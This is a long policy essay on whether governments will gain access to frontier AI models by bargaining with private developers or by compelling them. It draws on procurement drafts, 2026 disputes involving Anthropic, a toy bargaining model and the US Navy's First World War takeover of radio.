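# Will governments get access to frontier AI by bargaining with private developers, or by compelling them?

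## What governments want from AI developers, and two ways to get it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, and private companies build nearly all of them. Governments want to use these models in their offices, armies and intelligence agencies, to test them before public release, and sometimes to decide who else may use them. A government can bargain for such access, as a large customer with other favours to offer, or compel a developer to grant it.

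AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A model that helps a bank find flaws in its software can also help an intelligence agency find flaws in a foreign network. Governments faced much the same choice between bargaining and compulsion with earlier dual-use technologies, including radio, aircraft, atomic energy, cryptography and satellites.

### Who builds the models and how customers reach them

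Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them on their own, while universities built one alone and at most a handful more jointly with companies. Organisations in the United States helped build 50 of the models, and organisations in China helped build 30. OpenAI had the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. The exact shares mean little, because the research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand and "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". But the organisations that Stanford HAI ranks for 2025 include no government agencies, only companies, universities and one nonprofit institute.

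Training a model produces a list of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model outputs for any input. The largest published counts are about a trillion. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model or train it further without the developer. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models.

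The simplest way to use such a closed model is through the developer's own servers. The customer sends a request over the internet, and the developer's machines run the model and send back an answer. Software usually does this through an application programming interface, or API, which was the most common form of release in 2025, accounting for 45 of the 95 models. A cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft can also host a model on its machines and sell it along with its other services. For secret work, the model has to run on a network that the government has closed off from the public internet. The Pentagon grades its computing environments by "impact level". Level 6 is for information classified up to secret, and Level 7 is for highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

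Several companies may therefore stand between a government and a model. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US federal government, separated four roles in draft contract terms of June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists them as the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts and runs it, the integrator that adapts it to a task, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. One company can fill all four roles. If different companies fill them, an agency may never negotiate with the developer, and a refusal by any of them can stop the service.

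### Where a developer can set limits

A developer can restrict what customers do with a model through training, filters, and contract terms. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a nerve agent. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, so every copy has it unless someone trains it out. Filters are separate software that checks requests and answers and blocks some of them. Whoever operates the model can loosen them for one customer and keep them for another. Contract terms are the customer's promises about how it will use the model. Nothing technical enforces them, so they depend on the developer finding out about a breach and being willing to sue or cut off service.

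Developers already vary these limits by customer. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute think tank, describes it as a less powerful, public version of the company's Mythos 5, with restricted cyberattack capabilities.

The distinction matters when a government asks for the limits to be removed. An earlier draft of GSA's terms, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), would have given the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the company's own discretionary policies. The developer would have kept ownership of the base model, and the same paragraph did not require anyone to retrain it or alter its weights. So the draft would have removed the company's contractual limits, and presumably its filters, but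 left the limits from training. A model trained to refuse some lawful request would still refuse it, and the wording leaves unclear whether the seller would then be in breach.

Industry objected strongly, and the June draft was narrower. It limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract, and contractors would not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. But the draft kept one demand that bears on training, requiring contractors to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" according to what the administration calls unbiased AI principles, which include being truthful and avoiding "ideological dogmas".

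### The levels of access

In August 2026, Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One, which reported his remarks in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), added that "access" could mean using a company-run service, running a copy inside a government environment, or receiving a model for security testing. The full range is wider and, in rough order of increasing state control, includes paid use, use free of the developer's restrictions, testing before release, authority over release, custody of the weights and direction of training, and ownership.

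A government that pays to use AI models gets about what any large customer gets. In August 2026, federal agencies could start using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through a business version of ChatGPT that had passed the government's security review for cloud services (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). The models had been available to the public since July.

Use free of the developer's restrictions is limited by law but not by the company's usage policy. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Individual contracts may include further terms. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, Google's contract denies the company "any right to control or veto lawful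 government operational decision-making". Anthropic, which had refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, was not among the eight.

The White House wants protection from supplier interference as well as permission to use AI systems. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, the president told national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which their personnel depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that has agreed to drop its usage policy but still runs the servers would not meet that requirement.

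Testing before release lets a government learn what a model can do before others have it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Commerce Department, does this testing under voluntary agreements with developers. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models never released to the public. Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second channel in June. Under the order, developers may give the government access to "covered frontier models", those whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold, for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order's text provides only for a voluntary framework, although Fried writes that it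 requires companies to provide this access.

Release authority is the power to decide when, and to whom, a new model becomes available. The executive order gives the government a small share of this power, since officials and participating developers are to choose the early trusted partners together. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Within weeks, the administration went further than the order's text. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time.

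With custody of the weights, a state can run or alter a model without the developer. Any government can already get custody of open-weight models by downloading them. Companies guard the weights of closed models carefully, as the protection for weights in GSA's June draft shows. A copy on a classified network may come close to custody, depending on who operates the machines and who may change the model. Custody is also of little use without computers to run the model. NSPM-11 calls for a plan to commission high-security government facilities for advanced AI, which would make custody more practical.

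Direction of training ranges from adapting an existing model to deciding what the next one learns. GSA's March draft included a modest version, in which a contractor could train a model further for the government, but the government would own the customised model and nobody else could use it. Choosing the aims of a developer's main training run would be a much larger step.

Ownership comes last, though a small shareholding may give a government less control than a good contract, because a minority shareholder cannot ordinarily demand a model's weights or decide its release date. The American government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 President Trump showed interest in public stakes in leading AI developers, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

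A state can hold one of these levels without the others, even those that seem to lie below it, and one agency can hold a level that another lacks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 while the Pentagon, its parent department, had the company on a blacklist. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access to the model through the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. When the administration exercised something like release authority by restricting Mythos 5 in June, parts of the NSA temporarily lost ordinary use of it. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted that the White House has left open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme. An agency may therefore have custody of such a model on the day of its release without ever having tested it.

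### Bargaining and coercion

Commercial leverage is the bargaining power that comes from being able to buy, sell or refuse a deal. A frontier developer has a good deal of it because few companies can supply a comparable product, and a developer with many private customers can survive losing a government contract. Its leverage may grow after the sale. Fried argues that as AI becomes critical infrastructure, a provider's ability to suspend access itself becomes a source of strategic leverage.

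The state's most obvious assets are its money and the number of users it can bring. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, in its first five months. The state can also play suppliers against one another. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several. When the War Department announced its eight agreements, it said one aim was to avoid "vendor lock."

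A government can offer AI developers things that no private customer can. According to the Cairo Review, the leading developers need Washington's help with chips, electric power, permits and access to foreign markets, as well as contracts. Under NSPM-11, agencies are also to offer "willing" companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, and better protection for data centres. This security help is valuable to a company whose main asset is a file that a spy could copy.

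Coercion means getting access by legal order, penalty or seizure, or by a credible threat of one. One test is what the government does if a developer refuses. If it fines the developer, seizes its property or forbids it to sell to others, that is coercion. Taking its business elsewhere is not, since the developer only loses a customer. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and taken alone that is also not coercion. The test is less clear for permits and export licences, because an official who can speed one up can usually also slow it down, and a developer may not know whether it is being offered a faster decision or threatened with a slower one.

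An agreement made under threat falls between bargaining and coercion. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US government ordered it to cut off both models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions some weeks later, reportedly after Anthropic had agreed to strengthen safeguards and give the government access to future models before release. If those reports are right, the government did not order Anthropic to grant early access, but Anthropic agreed while the order was keeping its newest models from customers. Its consent is therefore weak evidence of what it would have accepted in an ordinary negotiation.

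Some critics see the same mixture in the testing programme. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the programme voluntary "in name only". In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, made the narrower point that a developer can decline to hand over its model but cannot decline or contest the NSA's decision to label that model a covered frontier model.

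Labels such as "voluntary" are therefore a poor guide to how a state got its access. Five questions are more useful. What did the state want, and at which level of access? What could it offer? What could it threaten, whether or not it carried out the threat? What did it get, which may be much less than it asked for? What losses followed, for the state as well as the developer? Losses are the easiest to overlook, because much of the harm can fall on people outside the dispute. The June order was aimed at foreigners' use of two models, but Americans lost access too. An official advisory council in France called the order "the materialization of the kill switch".

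## The argument that bargaining will give way to compulsion

Many people who write about AI expect governments to keep buying access to frontier models while the models matter little to national security, but to compel developers to provide it once the models matter a great deal. No single writer sets out every step, but together they make the following argument.

1. AI becomes decisive for the power of states.
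2. The state then wants assured access to the best models, and a veto over what their developers do with them.
3. Developers with large private revenue can afford to refuse.
4. No price will buy what they refuse.
5. The state has the legal and physical means to compel them.
6. So it will.

### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a strong version of this argument in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that AI would surpass human abilities within a few years, and that the US government would then gather frontier research into a national effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The idea has some official backing. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every mental task (Hastings-Woodhouse,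 *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). But such a programme need not compel anyone, since a government could in principle staff it by paying well.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, gave the argument its best-known form in March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* opens with the claim that international law is "fake" and goes on to say that it is ultimately a function of power. It then takes up a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons made by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Thompson writes that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have had an incentive to destroy the company. In a passage quoted by the blogger John Gruber (2026), Thompson concedes that current models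 do not rival the US military. But if they are heading that way, he sees only two outcomes: Anthropic accepts a subservient position and leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government "either destroys Anthropic or removes Amodei".

Some readers took this as a recommendation. The journalist Nilay Patel called it a "full-throated case for fascism", while Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations. Thompson has said he meant it as a description. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), an interview summary, he did not endorse the Pentagon's conduct and was critical of the administration's approach to digital surveillance. This section likewise treats the argument as a forecast.

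In a follow-up the next day, Thompson described the government as just another customer for a technology that companies had built for civilian markets, but predicted that it would turn to coercion if its commercial leverage fell short. RDCO's *Technological Scale and Government Control, Paramount/Netflix/Warner Bros* (2026), a set of notes on the piece, records the precedent he had in mind. Robert Noyce, who co-founded the chipmakers Fairchild and Intel, turned away from military work because civilian buyers offered more sales and more room for new ideas. The Pentagon's major modernization in the 1980s then relied on technology developed for civilians. This precedent seems to me to count against the forecast, or at least not for it, because the chipmakers put the military second and it still got what it needed. Unlike frontier AI, however, a chip does not come with a usage policy, and its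 supplier cannot switch it off after selling it.

Thompson returned to the subject in June, after the government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its newest models. Critics said the models were not powerful enough to justify the order. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* he replied that if this model was not powerful enough, "the next one will be, or the one after that". He may well be right, but his forecast is hard to prove wrong because he gave no date.

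In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economist Noah Smith gives a more general reason to expect compulsion. He argues that a state without a monopoly on force cannot make laws or defend itself, which is why Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun. He therefore expects every state to seek some control over frontier AI once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. This is a good reason for a state to stop private companies from commanding such a weapon, but a weaker reason to make them give the state access to it, since a ban on private tanks does not oblige anyone to build tanks for the army.

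One can also accept the first two steps but not the rest. Smith quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who agrees that private firms probably should not set policy limits on the military. Ball thinks the Pentagon should have cancelled Anthropic's contract and said publicly that such limits were unacceptable.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that governments have taken authority over the national security applications of every dual-use technology that materially alters state power, whoever invented it and whatever the inventors intended. Its examples are nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography.

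"Authority" means something different in nearly all of these cases. The American government developed nuclear weapons itself and has never allowed a private company to do so. In space launch, it licenses companies and is their most important early customer. It runs its own classified networks separately from the commercial internet, which is little evidence that it controls anyone else's. On cryptography, Grogan concedes that the government "ultimately lost the Crypto Wars", its long campaign for access to encrypted communications, though he thinks it first established the principle that such access was non-negotiable. A pattern that fits defeats as well as victories is of little use for predicting what will happen to AI.

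Grogan's account of the market is also in tension with his conclusion. He argues that open-weight models have caught up with closed ones, and that a government gains leverage by keeping several suppliers available. But a government in that position has less need to compel any of them. He also points out that the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that were nearly identical to those it had just rejected from Anthropic. He thinks officials objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's discretion to change or withdraw its service. If so, a deal was more achievable than he assumes.

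### Revenue, refusal and force

The private revenue that lets a developer refuse the government also gives the government something to threaten, and a company that can turn down one customer may still be unable to withstand a long attack on its business with all the others. Thompson wrote that Anthropic's fast-growing business with companies made a compromise with the government more important. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products endanger national security, and Smith thought that rigorous enforcement could cut the company off from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google and perhaps kill it. Grogan added that in early 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was profitable, and that both needed large amounts of outside capital.

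Outsiders can't easily check a developer's claim that it won't agree at any price, because a developer that only wants better terms has reason to say the same thing. One reason to believe the claim comes from *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of such a lab. According to the essay, a surprising share of the core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so another million matters less to them than the mission, prestige and interesting problems. Anthropic began when senior OpenAI employees left over disagreements about safety. These people may be willing to give up a lot of money, but a state can also offer other things, such as writing a developer's limits into law or into the contract.

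Few of these writers doubt that the state can compel developers. jhallard assumes that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law or use emergency powers. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a possible route under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. On a literal reading, the government could take so much of the country's computing power that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model, and it could do so without taking ownership of any company. She adds that lawyers and others dispute whether this would work in practice.

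The podcast host Robert Wiblin observes that Thompson applies a maxim about relations between states, that might makes right, within a single state. Within a country, judges, legislators, investors and voters can all make it difficult or damaging for a government to use its powers of compulsion, even where they cannot prevent it.

### A small bargaining model

A toy model with invented numbers can illustrate how much of the argument depends on the importance of AI and how much on other things.

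Suppose that one developer is reluctant to grant what the state wants, and that a rival is willing.

- *V* is the value to the state of full access to the reluctant developer's model.
- *r* is the share of *V* that the willing rival can supply.
- *c* is the developer's cost of conceding, whether in money, lost staff or principle. It is the lowest price the developer would accept.
- *K* is the state's cost of compelling the developer, including lawsuits, political trouble and lost goodwill.

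For simplicity, assume the rival's product is free. The state then gets *rV* from the rival, *V* − *K* from compulsion, and *V* minus the price if it buys from the reluctant developer. It will not pay that developer more than *K*, because it could compel for *K* instead, or more than (1 − *r*)*V*, the value the developer offers beyond what the rival supplies. So the state buys if *c* is below both *K* and (1 − *r*)*V*, compels if *K* is below both *c* and (1 − *r*)*V*, and otherwise uses the rival.

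| *V* | *r* | *c* | *K* | (1 − *r*)*V* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 30 | 50 | 10 | Rival |
| 1000 | 0.9 | 30 | 50 | 100 | Sale |
| 1000 | 0.9 | 80 | 50 | 100 | Compulsion |
| 1000 | 0.99 | 80 | 50 | 10 | Rival |

Suppose a rival's model already supplies 90 per cent of the value of access, conceding would cost the reluctant developer 30, and compelling it would cost the state 50. When access is worth 100, the developer adds only 10, which is too little to justify either a deal or compulsion. When access is worth 1000, the developer adds 100, and the two sides can agree on a price between 30 and 50. The state resorts to compulsion only when the developer's cost of conceding rises to 80, above the state's cost of compelling. If the rival's model improves until it supplies 99 per cent of the value, the developer again adds only 10, and the state no longer has reason to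 pursue it.

So *V* helps to determine whether the state pursues the reluctant developer at all. Once it does, the choice between buying and compelling depends on whether *c* or *K* is smaller, so higher stakes alone do not decide it.

Someone who expects compulsion can answer that the stakes will change the other numbers too. A developer may be more afraid of what the state will do with a stronger model, which raises *c*. Rivals may fall behind, which lowers *r*. In an emergency, courts and legislators may tolerate more, which lowers *K*. I think this is the best version of the argument, but each of these claims needs its own evidence, and some of the effects could run the other way. For example, if half the economy relies on a developer's models, an attack on that developer would do more damage, which raises *K*.

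The model also shows that a power to compel can matter even when nobody uses it. With *V* at 1000, the state might pay as much as 100 without the power, but at most 50 with it. The model also overstates how much the developer can demand, because it assumes that the developer holds out for its full cost even when it expects compulsion. A real developer might settle for much less if refusing meant losing a lawsuit and having to give the same access anyway, and the deal would then look like a sale even though the threat of compulsion had determined its terms.

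### Would better contracts be enough?

Governments may not have tried hard enough to be good customers. If a developer is reluctant mostly because of paperwork and slow decisions, a government can reduce that reluctance without threats.

*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, a doctoral thesis by Bowne (2023), has the best evidence for this view. Bowne surveyed business decision-makers at commercial AI firms and then interviewed some of them. About 79 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that the Pentagon was an attractive customer. Nearly 65 per cent were at least somewhat comfortable with lethal uses of their products, and only 11 per cent were uncomfortable. Contributing to national security was very or extremely important to 73 per cent when choosing a customer.

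The respondents disliked the Pentagon's buying process. Some 70 per cent preferred commercial contracting, and 79 per cent thought Pentagon contracts cost more to perform. Fewer than 4 per cent thought the barriers to entry were low. Bowne recommends wider use of "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. Under them, the Pentagon can start with a problem instead of a detailed specification, negotiate who owns the resulting intellectual property, and let the firm revise its product as it works.

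In the model, this reform would lower *c* for a reluctant developer and raise *r* by drawing in more willing firms. Both changes make compulsion less likely.

The survey is much weaker evidence about the few companies that build frontier models. Bowne finished the thesis in February 2023 and sampled firms of all sizes. The percentages move in steps of about 0.9, which implies roughly 111 respondents. The argument for compulsion requires only one refusal, from a firm whose model the state cannot replace, and that firm could easily be among the uncomfortable 11 per cent. A general question about lethal use also misses the disputes that matter most, as a firm might be happy to help soldiers choose targets but refuse to let a weapon fire without a soldier's involvement. Bowne acknowledges that the questions about ethics lacked context. Executives answered them, but researchers may be the most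 likely to resign over a military contract.

Even so, the survey is good evidence that governments don't generally have to force AI companies to work with the military. For the lower levels of access, a government may need only better contracts.

### Control without ownership

Other writers expect the state to tighten its control step by step while leaving developers privately owned, which is usually called soft nationalization. A government can require reports and security measures, vet staff and customers, ration computing power, or ask for a seat on the board, and it can use more of these tools as its worries grow. It may never need to own a developer, because it wants only to control certain uses of AI.

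The Cairo Review describes three stages by which this might happen in the United States. The first is visibility, in which the government uses mandatory reports, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters to learn what developers are doing. The second is conditional permission, in which officials gain access to training runs and a say over some deployments, who may use a model, and whether a developer may publish its weights. The third is operational integration, which involves classified development, secure facilities, priority access to chips and power, and some government direction of how developers use their capacity. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if these measures fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

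Four kinds of event could push Washington towards the last stage or beyond it:

- a model crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning;
- the government learns too late about a major training run or deployment, or cannot evaluate it independently;
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models;
- a geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

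The Cairo Review expects developers to become much like today's defence contractors. They would remain private but hold security clearances, report to the government and give it priority in a crisis. Washington could not quickly resolve the questions that a direct takeover would raise about compensation, intellectual property, liability, antitrust and the constitution.

This is persuasive as a forecast about ownership. The legal obstacles are real, though they would constrain a government less if it believed the country's survival was at stake. But the forecast does not settle whether bargaining will give way to compulsion, because a government can compel a company without owning any of it, as it does with mandatory reporting. Other parts of soft nationalization, such as classified development contracts, may be ordinary deals. Soft nationalization could therefore be mostly bargains or mostly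 orders, depending on what happens to a developer that refuses.

The forecast is also hard to refute, since almost any new contact between officials and developers can count as another step toward compulsion. It would count strongly against the forecast if one of the four events occurred and the government did nothing, or if the government gave up controls it already had.

Military dependence may both encourage and discourage compulsion. It gives the state a stronger reason to want assured access, as The Cairo Review says, but makes a fight with the developer more dangerous for the state. Control can also drive customers away. The Cairo Review warns that each expansion of Washington's leverage over releases makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive because users see them as less exposed to American intervention.

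### What compulsion does to a lab

jhallard grants the government nearly everything. The essay assumes that officials want control, that the law will not stop them, and that they will act. It then asks what they would have at the end.

The imagined scenario starts with a dispute between a government and an AI lab over contract terms, like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. The government forces the lab to provide an existing model on the government's terms. Within three months the model is no longer at the frontier, so officials come back for the newest one. They get it without contractual limits, but it still refuses some military requests because the lab trained the refusals into the weights. Officials demand a retrained version. The lab objects that nobody can compel it to make a product that does not exist, but it loses the legal fight.

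From here the lab begins to decline. Staff stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, and the retrained model takes twice as long as it should. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Managers reorganise their teams, which slows everyone else. Investors begin to price in political risk, which is serious for a company valued at about 25 times its revenue and committed to buying tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing. The government cannot let the company fail, so it guarantees the debts and takes board seats in return. The seats bring clearances, reporting and delay. The government ends up controlling a company that has lost the lead to a competitor, another country or open-weight models.

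The scenario is invented, as jhallard says, and depends on a series of misfortunes, but the mechanism behind it is more believable than the full sequence. Much of what makes a lab good is what particular people know and how they work together, and a government cannot seize that. A court order seems unlikely to produce a working team if money could not. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each, and it had still not caught up with the top American labs when jhallard wrote in early 2026.

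The same problem limits most of the other tools that jhallard considers. The government could move chips, power and data centres to a more cooperative lab, but that lab would still need to know how to use them. It could also hand over the uncooperative lab's data and training methods, though some of those depend on that lab's own systems. Loans and subsidies are quick, but money is rarely a frontier lab's main constraint. Visa controls could steer foreign researchers towards approved companies, or scare them away from all of them. Selective regulation can cripple an uncooperative lab but does little to improve a cooperative one.

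The bargaining model can include this effect. If compulsion destroys a share *d* of the value of access, the state gets (1 − *d*)*V* − *K* by compelling and *rV* by using the rival. Compulsion is worse than using the rival whenever *d* is larger than 1 − *r*, however large *V* becomes. If the rival supplies 90 per cent of the value, for example, compulsion is worse once it destroys more than 10 per cent. So when there is a good rival and labs are fragile, higher stakes do not strengthen the case for compulsion.

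A government might compel a lab even if doing so would slow the lab's research. Officials might not foresee the damage, because they can observe benchmark scores and compliance reports much more easily than the pace of research. The government might need only the current model, for a war that will end before the model is out of date. jhallard accepts that some military uses do not require the newest system. Or the government might mainly want to keep a model away from others, in which case slowing the lab may not matter to it, or may even be part of the aim.

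jhallard also raises a problem for the whole argument, which is that labs are trying to automate their own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, because they can leave. A lab run by 15 executives and a largely automated research process is much easier, since governments know how to put pressure on executives. The state might then get what it wants by waiting, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience". If this is right, the fragility of labs protects them now but will protect them less as their models improve. This seems to me the most serious reason to think that more capable AI will lead to compulsion, because here the improvement in the models is itself what lowers the state's cost.

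### Rejecting state control outright

Adam Thierer thinks governments should not take control of AI companies, whether gradually or suddenly. His paper for the R Street Institute, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), responds to a series of proposals from mid-2026. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for the government to own half of each large AI company, and administration officials had reportedly discussed taking shares in some of them or sharing their profits. Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and these stakes and partnerships "soft" nationalization. The Cairo Review uses "soft" more broadly, to include reporting rules and control over releases.

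Thierer's main argument is that nobody knows in advance which technical approaches or products will turn out best, and that people find out through competition. A government that owns part of the industry has to decide which companies to support and which methods to develop, and he says it will make these choices for political reasons. He adds that past state control of communications technology shows dangers for free speech as well as for innovation. He would deal with the risks and gains of AI through broad-based taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

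This is an argument about what governments ought to do, and a government may ignore it. But it also points to a drawback of compulsion that officials could miss if they consider only one company, which is that other companies see how that company is treated. Ball made a similar point about the threats against Anthropic. He thought the government was telling every investor and corporation in America to do business on its terms or lose the business. If compelling one developer discourages investment in all of them, then *K* is higher than the dispute alone suggests, and the rivals that the state hoped to fall back on may be weaker too.

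Thierer's alternative still involves compulsion, since a general regulation is a legal order like any other, but officials cannot easily use it to punish a single company for refusing a contract. The government could use general rules to learn much of what it wants to know about new models, for instance by requiring every developer to report test results. It could not use them to put a particular model on a classified network without the developer's limits. A government that followed Thierer's advice would have to find a developer willing to sell on those terms, and would sometimes have to go without the model.

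## Radio and aircraft in the First World War

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, private companies owned many of its radio stations and the main patents on aircraft. The government took over the stations within days. It also gained the power to take the aircraft patents, but the manufacturers agreed to share them before it used that power.

### Why the Navy wanted radio

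Radio was the only way to send a message to a ship beyond the horizon. From 1913 the US Navy bought increasingly powerful transmitters from the Federal Telegraph Company of California, which gave it the best long-distance network of the time. The Navy had no trouble buying the technology, but Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, also wanted to control everyone else's use of it.

Daniels argued partly on practical grounds, because stations on similar frequencies drowned each other out. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) summarises a letter of December 1916 in which he complained of interference, duplicated effort and poor discipline on the air. He added that the stations had to be in government hands before the first hint of war.

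Foreign ownership worried the Navy at least as much. The largest private operator, American Marconi, was a subsidiary of the British Marconi company, and foreigners held more than half of its shares. Most telegraph cables to Europe ran through Britain, whose wartime censors delayed American messages. Many Americans believed that the censors also passed commercial secrets to British firms, although Aitken (1985) notes in *The Continuous Wave* that conclusive evidence was hard to find. Long-distance radio could bypass the cables, but messages would still be under British control if a British company controlled both ends of the link.

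### Taking stations and buying them

The Radio Act of 1912 already allowed the government to take over the stations. Every licence issued under it provided that in time of war or "public peril or disaster" the president could close the station, remove its equipment or let a government department use it, with just compensation to the owner. President Wilson therefore did not have to claim an inherent power to seize property, a power the Supreme Court later limited.

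The US government first took over radio stations while the country was still neutral. In September 1914 the Navy took control of a German-built station at Tuckerton, New Jersey, to stop it from sending secret military messages. Another German station, at Sayville on Long Island, nominally belonged to an American company. The Commerce Department refused it a licence, using a newly installed transmitter as the pretext, and the Navy took it over in July 1915. The Navy then ran the station commercially and took in almost $1 million in 1916.

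On April 6, 1917, the day the United States declared war, President Wilson signed *Executive Order No. 2585* (State Department, 1917), which directed the Navy to take over every radio station it needed and allowed it to close the rest. The Navy took the long-distance stations of Federal Telegraph and American Marconi, closed about 28 of the 67 private coastal stations as redundant, and merged the others with its own 49. Later that month, Navy Secretary Daniels ordered all other stations dismantled until the end of the war and threatened to confiscate any that were not.

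These powers would end with the emergency, so Daniels began to buy property he already controlled. On May 15, 1918, the Navy paid $1.6 million for Federal Telegraph's patents and stations, both of which it could already use. According to Aitken, the Navy bought them to keep the patents from British Marconi, which had been about to buy them for the same sum.

The purchase achieved little. The basic patents on this kind of transmitter were open to anyone in Britain, and a former Federal engineer was already building such transmitters there. About $480,000 of the Navy's money went as a commission to a firm that Federal's president secretly controlled. In March 1921 the Navy gave the patents back for nothing, keeping only a licence to use them.

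The Navy next tried to buy the radio sets that American Marconi leased to merchant ships. The company objected that its coastal stations would be worthless without those sets and insisted that the Navy buy the stations too. On November 30, 1918, nearly three weeks after the armistice, the government paid $1.45 million for 45 coastal stations and 330 ship installations. The company had negotiated the price, but the Navy was already running its stations and wanted to put it out of the business. By December the Navy owned all but 16 of the country's commercial shore stations, according to the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918).

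### Congress refuses a monopoly

Daniels hoped Congress would accept what he had already done. A bill to extend government control had reached a House committee in January 1917, but the approach of war interrupted the hearings. He had the hearings revived in December 1918, this time to seek a permanent Navy monopoly of commercial radio.

The purchases hurt Daniels's case for the bill. Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania told him that the Navy had taken over the commercial systems "without the consent of Congress", after the committee had declined to approve such purchases. Some members later threatened to impeach him over the Marconi deal. Radio companies, amateurs and civilian scientists opposed the bill, and the Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won control of the next Congress. Government control of the telegraph during the war had also left few people in either party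 wanting more of it.

The Navy's best argument was that preventing interference required a single authority. But as Aitken points out, this was a reason for the government to allocate frequencies and set technical standards, which it could do without owning any stations. On January 16, 1919, the committee voted unanimously to set the bill aside, and Congress never took it up again. Aitken thinks Daniels might have won control of just the coastal stations if he had asked for less.

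The Navy could not keep its hold on the radio industry, even though it had physical possession of nearly all of it, a war record and a plausible security argument. In terms of the previous section's bargaining model, compulsion was easy for the state in 1917 and became very difficult within two years, although radio had only become more useful.

### How officials helped to create RCA

By then the Navy had a more urgent problem. British Marconi wanted to buy General Electric's Alexanderson alternators, machines that produced a steady radio signal strong enough to cross the Atlantic reliably. It offered about $3 million for 24 complete transmitters, and then a further $1 million towards development costs. If the sale went through, Marconi companies would control both ends of the transatlantic service and have the best equipment for it.

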